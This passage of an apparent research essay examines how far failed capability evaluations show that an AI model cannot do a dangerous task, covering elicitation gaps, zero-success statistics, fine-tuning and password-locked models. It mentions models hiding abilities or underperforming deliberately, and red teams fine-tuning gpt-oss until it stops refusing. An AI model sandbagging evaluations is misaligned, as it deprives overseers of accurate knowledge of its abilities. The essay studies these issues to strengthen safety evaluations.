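Better elicitation doesn't always help. In the buffer overflow tests, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21 over twenty attempts. In the corrected version of the crash tests, two of the four models did slightly worse on a single attempt with Naptime than without it (GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.27 to 0.22). Glazunov and Brand think a model has to be fairly capable to benefit from a complicated set of tools, because it must ask for the source code, write working Python, run the program and report the result without making a mistake.

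The puzzles produced similar results. When Apple gave the models it was testing the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same number of disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the puzzle. The pair began to struggle with as few as four disks, often making legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

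Larger budgets have also made no difference in some subjects. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak.

Results like these make an inability more believable, but each covers only the conditions tested, and a small change in those conditions can make a large difference. With Naptime and twenty attempts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on the buffer overflow tests, far behind the two stronger models. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that the prompt, which followed Meta's, didn't state that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. They added one sentence stating this, and the score rose to 0.72. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo but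 don't report trying it, so the small size of that model's gain, from 0.19 to 0.21, may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

### When a later model succeeds

Many of the best-known reversals in AI came from a new model succeeding where older ones had failed, not from testing the same model differently. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

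Anyone who said in 2025 that AI would not be able to do this kind of work for many years was wrong. But the new score doesn't show that anybody underestimated the agents of 2025. Those agents might do no better today, or they might do much better with scaffolding built since. Finding out would require rerunning the old weights under new conditions. The phrase "the best agent", like "the best current model", makes it easy to miss that the old and new scores come from different agents.

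When an old model is compared with a new one, the test conditions may also differ, not just the weights. For example, Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, so the difference between 2.5 and 41.3 per cent may not come from the weights alone. AISI found that the measured rate of progress depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, time horizons on its cyber tasks rose about 60 per cent faster when it estimated them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so tests at the smaller budget had underestimated them more.

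A developer also can't conclude from the latest model's failure at a task that an earlier model, which may still be in use, is unable to do it. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

If a later model succeeds where an earlier one failed, the developer needs a new safety case for the later model, but the old case may still be sound for the earlier one. If the same weights succeed under new conditions, the old case relied on a false premise from the start, even if nobody could have known it at the time.

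### How often do retests reverse a finding?

None of the studies above estimates how often findings of inability turn out to be wrong. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of weak elicitation in that article "cherry-picked", and adds that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis.

AISI's 8 per cent is the closest figure to a rate, because it is based on both the tasks that a larger budget made solvable and those where it made no difference. It covers only one kind of change, on one institute's cyber tasks. It is also a share of all the tasks, including those the models had already solved with 10 million tokens, so the share of *failures* that the larger budget reversed must be higher. If the models had left half of the tasks unsolved at 10 million tokens, for example, that share would be 16 per cent.

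A list of known reversals is a poor guide to how often findings of inability are wrong, because people don't choose at random what to retest or publish. Suppose that a hundred out of a thousand such findings are wrong. Researchers retest the thirty that look most doubtful and find that twenty are wrong. They publish eighteen of these reversals but only two of the ten confirmations, which are less interesting. A reader of the published retests would see that eighteen out of twenty findings, or 90 per cent, were reversed, although only 10 per cent of all the findings are wrong. The reader also wouldn't learn about the other eighty-two wrong findings.

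So selection can make errors look more common than they are among findings in general, while also hiding most of them. Some of the hidden errors may be serious. An attacker who gets a model to do something its developer thought impossible has no reason to announce it, and a responsible researcher may decide that the method is too dangerous to publish.

Even without selection, a finding that has survived three retests may still fall to a fourth.

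The known cases refute the general assumption that competent evaluators will find a model's best performance in the ordinary course of testing. Meta, Apple and AISI all have capable researchers, and in each case a change of prompt, setting or budget produced a much higher score from the same model. A developer who relies on the coverage premise therefore has to defend it for the specific model and task, and can't use these cases to estimate how likely the premise is to be false.

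Researchers could estimate how often published findings of inability would be overturned by retesting a random sample, with a fixed amount of effort for each finding, and reporting every result. Experiments in which researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model are easier to score, because the researchers know the ability is there, but they can't show how often developers' published findings are wrong. The main obstacle to retesting a random sample would be access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get little information and can only send a model prompts and read its answers. The outside evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also point out that repeating an evaluation requires access to the same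 model even after newer versions have replaced it.

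## How much does a run of failures show?

Even without a retest, we can infer something about the fifty-first attempt from the number of failures if we assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others.

### The bound after zero successes

Let *p* be the model's chance of success on each attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians exclude any *p* that would give the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest *p* that remains satisfies:

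(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
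| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done fifty operations without a complication may still have a true complication rate of nearly 6 per cent.

The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3 per cent, a hundred straight failures would have been surprising. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero. It also doesn't give a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3 per cent, because to get a probability we also need to know how likely the ability seemed before the tests.

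### Attackers can try again too

After a hundred failures, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3 per cent. At that rate, someone who made another hundred attempts would succeed at least once 95 per cent of the time. A hundred failures therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who tried as many times as the evaluators would nearly always succeed at least once. At AISI's average of about $10 per long attempt, even the "Technical Non-Expert" could afford a hundred attempts.

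Suppose a developer wants to show that this attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once in a hundred attempts. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.05 per cent. Showing this takes about 5,840 failures, which would cost about $58,000. Evaluators who rely on counting failures need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker to meet this standard, however many attempts the attacker has.

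Evaluators can sometimes learn more from a run of failures than how many there were. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that ask for dangerous information, such as how to make a toxic gas. If the prompts have different chances *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and much of it often comes from the few most effective prompts. Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely each prompt was to produce a specific harmful text, rather than waiting for harmful answers to appear. They found that the highest of these chances grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

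The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt to what they see, though real attackers do.

### How much a clean result should change our minds

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the company lab APIsec Research Labs, works out how far a person's beliefs should move when no prompt in a safety test produces a harmful answer. The same mathematics applies to a run of failures at a dangerous task.

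Excluding a harm rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 clean prompts, and excluding 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Both figures come from solving the zero-success bound for *n*. Kaur then calculates a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. In Kaur's main example, the elevated rate is *p* and the acceptable rate is half of it, so the ratio for *n* clean prompts is [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

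For a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, the ratio is 0.073 if *p* is 1 per cent. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7 per cent. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and that probability should fall only from 50 to 44 per cent. Kaur expresses this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves or doubles the odds. The clean result provides 3.78 bits when *p* is 1 per cent and 0.375 when it is 0.1 per cent.

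A single harmful answer among the 520 provides 0.625 bits at the 0.1 per cent rate, more than a run with no harmful answers. The two provide the same amount at a rate of about 0.13 per cent, or one in 750. Below that rate a harmful answer provides more, and above it a run without one does. If the test has ten times as many prompts, the rate at which the two are equal is ten times lower.

Kaur uses the upper range to defend benchmarks: at a 1 per cent rate, finding no harmful answers is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as finding one. But at that rate we would expect about five harmful answers in 520, and at half that rate between two and three, so finding only one is also evidence for the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this effect, which begins at a rate of about 0.27 per cent. Finding no harmful answers therefore outweighs evidence of danger only when the rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 per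 cent.

For a claim of inability, the alternative to "the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time" is usually "it never succeeds", not "it succeeds half as often". The likelihood ratio is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and 520 failures provide about twice as much evidence as they do against the "half as often" alternative, 7.5 bits if *p* is 1 per cent and 0.75 bits if it is 0.1 per cent. This comparison also has no crossing point, because one genuine success refutes "never".

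Evaluators can't feasibly run enough trials for an unbroken series of failures to be strong evidence against very rare successes. Kaur shows that if they can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, then even if every prompt fails, the result cannot halve the odds that the system has the elevated rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur adds that this limit would change if someone found a way to elicit rare harms without needing proportionally more trials for rarer ones.

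Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come close to such a method. In one example, they fine-tuned a small open model to write secure code. Two thousand runs typically produced no insecure answers, but that doesn't show that the rate was zero. They then reversed the effect of the fine-tuning on the model's token probabilities and exaggerated the reversal until insecure answers became common. From the rate they measured there, they calculated the rate for the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

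The method needs full token probabilities from the model before and after fine-tuning, which a developer has but most outsiders do not. It is also designed for behaviour that fine-tuning has made rare, so it would not reveal an ability the model would show only if given a new tool.

### Testing for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as something evaluators have to establish. Evaluators choose a threshold, the success rate that would matter for policy. They then run *n* independent trials and use the number of successes to decide whether they can conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 1 per cent and there are no successes, they need at least 299 trials to draw that conclusion.

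A good test should also clear models whose true success rate is below the threshold, and the chance that it does so is its *power*. Requiring zero successes can make the power low. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the threshold, has about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and so not being cleared. Evaluators can raise the power by using a longer test that allows one or two successes.

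Long tests are expensive, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version, in which the evaluators weigh the evidence after each trial and stop when it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average. The evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps checking an ordinary test and stops when the result suits them will exceed the stated 5 per cent error rate.

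Testing for several capabilities at once also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated capabilities, and the evaluators accept a 5 per cent chance of error on each. The chance that they wrongly clear at least one is 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, one of those that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the 5 per cent among the ten tests, so each capability needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

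Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators ran too few trials to support what they or others concluded, though the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

### What counts as one attempt

What *n* failures show depends on what the evaluators repeat. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the outcome of an attempt, which varies from one try to the next, from the underlying chance of success, which is fixed for a given agent and task but differs between tasks. A hundred failures against one test network put an upper bound of 3 per cent on the chance of success against that network, and no bound on the chance against any other. One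 failure against each of a hundred randomly chosen networks puts the same bound on the *average* chance across networks. A model that always gets into three networks in every hundred, and never into the rest, would fit that bound, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for the networks it can get into.

Most safety benchmarks try many prompts only a few times each. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three samples per prompt, 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs produced no bad answers. But three clean answers are compatible with a rate of bad answers as high as 63 per cent. When Broadwater took between 20 and 100 samples per prompt, some prompts that had looked safe sometimes produced a bad answer, and most estimates of the rate of bad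 answers stabilised only after 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

Broadwater also reports that the estimated rates rose with the number of samples. This is odd, because if the samples are independent, three tries should give the right rate on average, and extra samples should only make it clearer which prompts account for that rate.

Attempts may also be too similar to count separately. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails on one version will tend to fail on the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of attempts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.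 When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole session as a single trial.

Splitting a task into stages can give a much smaller upper bound on the chance of success from the same number of failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 test in which two Gemini models attempted a task called "Implement paper". The testers divided the task into four milestones and ran each model ten times at each milestone from a prepared starting point. Each model failed all forty of its runs, and the testers reported that the chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper bound of about 9 per cent at the same level of confidence.

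The difference comes from combining the chances at the four milestones. The calculation assumes that the four success rates are unrelated, so a model that does better than expected at one milestone is no more likely to do so at the others. It also assumes that the prepared starting points resemble the ones the model would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites other research in which such estimates understated how often models completed the whole task.

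### Conditions outside the sample

All these bounds apply only to attempts made under the same conditions as the tested ones. Suppose a model always breaks into a network when it has a browser and never does without one. Evaluators who leave the browser off can record 10,000 failures and correctly report an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the success rate. They made no attempts with the browser, so their results place no bound on the success rate with it, which is 100 per cent.

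The same is true of an untried fine-tuning method or a larger token budget. Repeating Meta's original prompt more often, without Naptime's tools, would have measured more precisely how well the model did with that prompt, but not what it could do with the tools. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the tests to actual use, a rate of zero in the tests places no upper bound on the rate in use. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on other questions from that set, but object that real tasks do not come from such a set.

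A condition that evaluators rarely include is nearly as troublesome as one they leave out. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then driven in a region where it snows constantly. If the condition appears in a share *ε* of the test queries, evaluators who sample at random need 1/*ε* queries on average to meet it once. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting it, they need about 3/*ε*, which is the rule of three again. If one test drive in a thousand involves snow, they need about 3,000 drives, and a single snowy drive is still little evidence of how often the car will crash in snow.

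### Can failures count against a hidden ability?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero harmful events how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The bounds above deal only with the numbers. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI models, because a model may have an ability that the tests were unlikely to bring out.

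Besides comparing two rates, Kaur compares a model that can produce a harmful output with one that is incapable of it "under any elicitation procedure", which is the all-conditions reading of "cannot". Kaur gives a null result a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this second comparison, "whatever n is", on the grounds that harmful outputs are so rare that a capable model is nearly as likely as an incapable one to produce none. If that is right, a run of failures is almost no evidence of inability.

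Bayes' rule shows when this is right. Let C be the hypothesis that the model is capable, P(C) its probability before the tests, and *m* the chance that the tests miss a capable model. An incapable model always fails, so the probability that the model is capable, given that it failed, is:

P(C | failure) = *m* P(C) / [*m* P(C) + 1 − P(C)]

The likelihood ratio of the failure is *m*. If the tests would almost certainly miss a capable model, *m* is close to 1 and failure changes nothing, as Kaur says. But if a capable model would probably have succeeded, *m* is small and failure is good evidence of inability.

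Suppose that before the tests there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is capable, and that the tests miss a capable model 30 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, the model is capable in 200 and fails anyway in 60 of them. In the other 800 it is incapable and always fails. Capable models therefore account for 60 of the 860 failures, or about 7 per cent. Failing the tests lowers the probability that the model is capable from 20 to about 7 per cent, which is useful evidence, but whether that is low enough for a release depends on what the model could do.

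The words "whatever n is" are also too strong. If a capable model succeeds in 0.1 per cent of attempts under the tested conditions, it has a 59 per cent chance of failing all of 520 attempts, but less than a 1 per cent chance of failing all of 5,000. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 for every *n* only if the capable model would never succeed under those conditions.

Kaur supplies much of this reply a page later, when discussing skilled attack campaigns. Suppose a campaign elicits harm from 90 per cent of models with elevated risk and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, that provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, as much as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Evaluators can confirm the 90 per cent figure only by trying the campaign on a model known to have the ability, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports doing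 this.

If a second round of tests has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a capable model, another failure lowers the 7 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if the tests miss capable models because nobody provides a browser, repeating them without one leaves the figure at 7 per cent. Evaluators then have to find and fix the cause of the misses, for example by improving the elicitation.

A single figure for *m* also hides differences between capable models. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), tests vary in their sensitivity to different levels of danger, and the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold increases the further past the threshold the model is. Tests are therefore most likely to miss models that have only just crossed it.

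### Where the starting probability comes from

The result depends heavily on the probability assigned before the tests, as the table shows.

| Chance of being capable before the tests | After failure, if tests miss 10% | If tests miss 30% | If tests miss 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 18% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 23% | 47% |

The evaluators cannot avoid this by choosing a "neutral" starting point. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral. After ten trials without an event, these assumptions gave 95 per cent limits on the rate that ranged from almost zero to 24 per cent.

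One recommendation is to use what is already known. In one example, 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the rate of such reactions. But doctors know that the old dye causes them in 0.15 per cent of patients, and if we start by assuming that the new one is probably similar, the limit falls to 0.11 per cent. For an AI model, the starting probability could draw on how its predecessors did and how well it handles related tasks. People will disagree about this figure, and a developer who publishes it alongside the miss rate lets readers substitute their own.

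Both figures also depend on what "capable" means. Suppose the 20 per cent in the example is the chance that the model would succeed under some condition that a particular criminal group could create. Suppose there is a further 20 per cent chance that it would succeed only under conditions beyond the group's reach, which the evaluators would always miss because they designed their tests to match the group. The chance that the model is capable under at least one condition is then 40 per cent before the tests. After the model fails them, that chance is still about 30 per cent, while the chance that the group could succeed is 7 per cent.

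## What evidence could support a claim that reaches beyond the tests?

The 7 per cent figure for the criminal group depends on the assumption that the tests miss a capable model 30 per cent of the time. A developer who relies on such a figure, or on the coverage premise, needs reason to think that a model able to do the task would have done it in the tests. The most direct way to get this evidence is to train the model to do the task and see whether it still fails.

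### Fine-tuning as an upper bound

Evaluators can't try every prompt, but fine-tuning automates part of the search. They train the model on good examples of the task, or reward its better attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the results. If the model already has most of what the task requires, small adjustments should be enough, even if no evaluator would have thought of the right prompt. If the model still fails after further training stops helping, that is a reason to doubt that any prompt would work.

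Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound, and then asks what has to be true for it to succeed. The answer depends on how the model might come to perform better than it did in the tests. Other people may prompt, equip or fine-tune it more skilfully than the evaluators did, or the model itself may do better in ordinary use because something in the real inputs brings the ability out.

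When the threat comes from people, Redwood Research thinks the answer depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands in for, and both sides can read about any better fine-tuning method that is published. But no red team can stand in for every machine learning researcher in the world over several years, so the tests can bound what attackers could get the system to do only for a fixed deployment, and the developer has to repeat them as methods improve.

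When the concern is the model itself, the bound depends on how well the training works. The training tasks must be similar enough to the test tasks that whatever limits the model on the test tasks also limits it in training. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model has an unusual problem with one of the test tasks, the training won't address it.

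The training also has to favour the model's best performance, which is difficult if people can't demonstrate or recognise that performance. Evaluators have some advantage, since a person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of a task that an agent does in five minutes. But the best method for a person may not be the best for the model. Redwood Research points out that AI agents working on RE-Bench check their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Training an agent to work like an expert could therefore make it perform worse.

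Developers may have too few good examples to train on, because they are expensive to produce. Training on examples may also fail to bring out some abilities. For instance, a future model might learn from much shorter tasks how to learn on the job over a month, even though nobody knows how to train it directly over such a long period. A model might also underperform deliberately. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

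When a model succeeds at a task after fine-tuning, it can be hard to tell whether the fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The difference doesn't matter for a claim about attackers who can fine-tune the model themselves, but it does for a claim about attackers who only have a chat window. Success after fine-tuning doesn't show that these attackers could succeed, though failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that they couldn't than failure without it.

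### A worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which is close to a definition of the threat-model reading.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag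 challenges with a command line.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The fine-tuned model stayed below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the team had built extra training data for that skill. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help either.

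This is good evidence for a threat-model claim, because the claim specifies an actor and the testers had at least the resources they attributed to that actor. Building some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so this was an even stricter test of claims about novices.

It has two weaknesses. First, the comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, so if the company underestimated o3, it may have underestimated gpt-oss too. Second, the test used the best methods OpenAI had in 2025, but anyone who downloaded the weights can apply newer ones. If OpenAI repeated the test and found that the claim had become false, it couldn't take the weights back.

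### Abilities locked on purpose

When a model fails after fine-tuning, evaluators don't know whether it lacks the ability or the training was inadequate. Researchers can settle this in an experiment by hiding an ability they know the model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. In the programming experiment, for example, a model with seven billion parameters imitated the poor code of one with a billion. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Because they could measure the score with the password, they knew how much of the ability each method failed to recover.

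| Method | How much of the ability it recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Nearly all of it in programming and mathematics, often from very few examples. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. On criticising code, the score stayed well below the score with the password. |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations | Often only part of it, however many demonstrations they used |
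| Rewarding correct answers, with no demonstrations | Most of it in programming and in criticising code, but less in mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were very poor |

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others, in many cases even when each area had its own password.

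The results with weaker demonstrations are less reassuring, because evaluators of a dangerous ability may have no better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in 2024 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and that their own findings weaken the conclusions such a test can support. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is least reliable when a model is better at the task than any available demonstrator, which is also when its ability is greatest.

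Experiments like these are the best available way to estimate the miss rate, but the estimate applies to abilities that researchers have hidden, and others may go unnoticed for different reasons. The method of hiding makes some difference. In a small experiment with chains of simple functions, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards. Redwood Research adds that an experiment can only check whether a method recovers a level of performance that somebody has already seen.

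Greenblatt and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to abilities that some prompt could bring out. They exclude prompts that effectively provide the ability, such as a French–English dictionary in a translation test, and they say that fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model would gain from tools or scaffolding. Meta's evaluators therefore could not have used a near-perfect record on locked models to predict what GPT-4 Turbo could do with a debugger.

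### Failing at much easier tasks

A developer can make up for imperfect elicitation with a *safety margin*. If the model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, the evaluators can still be right that it can't do the dangerous task, even if they missed a good deal of its ability.

Wallace and colleagues reason this way about cyberattacks. They used five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, and expected that a security professional could break into all of them. They regard poor performance on these networks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. Success would not prove that a model was dangerous, since real company networks are more complicated.

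How large the margin has to be depends on how much an attacker could improve on the evaluators' result. On AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token budget raised one model's time horizon about sixfold. Suppose that a dangerous operation would take a skilled person 200 hours. A model with a measured time horizon of 40 minutes would need to improve 300-fold, so another sixfold gain would leave it far short. A model with a measured horizon of 50 hours would need only a fourfold gain. (Time horizons assume success 80 per cent of the time, so an attacker who can accept a lower success rate would need less than this.)

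The margin has to be measured in task difficulty, because a low score on one task can mislead. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored close to zero on a single attempt at the original buffer overflow tests. Those scores might have suggested a wide margin for each model. Only testing with the Naptime tools showed that GPT-4 Turbo had far more hidden ability.

Margins also assume that a model which fails at easy tasks will fail at hard ones, so difficulty has to mean difficulty for the model. The assumption usually holds for people, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that language models may solve very hard college mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

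### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe method describes difficulty in more detail, rating each question on 18 scales that include logical reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a language model assigns the ratings using written rules. A model that has answered enough rated questions gets an ability score on each scale, equal to the level at which it succeeds half the time.

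In their example, a system has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. A safety case could use this kind of prediction because it also explains the failure. If the explanation is that the model cannot plan over many steps, a reviewer can check it on other tasks and get some idea of which improvements would make the claim out of date.

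They tested the method on 15 language models and 16,108 questions. They scored its predictions by the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

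*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) likens a model's set of scores to a fingerprint, and Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the preprint, GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71 per cent accurate for that model on that set.

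These predictions could inform the step from proxy tasks to real ones, which safety cases often leave to expert opinion, but they are still too imprecise for claims about rare successes. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. An error of that size hardly matters to a company choosing a model for customer service. But it could easily hide the difference between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds 4 per cent of the time, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

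Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their set has very few questions at the highest levels and few tests of how models act over many steps. Dangerous tasks are likely to require both high ability and action over many steps. The ability scores also come from running each model in only one way. They can help predict how the same model will do on another task, but they don't show how it will do with a debugger or after fine-tuning.

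### Models that never learned the material

So far, all the evidence comes from watching what a model does. A developer may also know something about how the model was made, for example that its training data left out a dangerous subject. Feakins and colleagues asked for this kind of evidence.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. They tested the models on relatively harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous kind. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they weren't given a list of possible answers, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

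The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more.

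They suspect that an attacker would struggle most to find good training material. The dataset they used is part of a collection that reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering could support a claim about Goemans and colleagues' "Technical Non-Expert", who has up to $1,000, as long as nobody publishes a suitable dataset, but it would do little to support a claim about a state.

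Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much easier than fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts how a model processes a chosen subject, largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and the summaries together. So the claim "the model cannot answer questions about this subject" may be true of a filtered model by itself but no longer hold once that model has a search engine.

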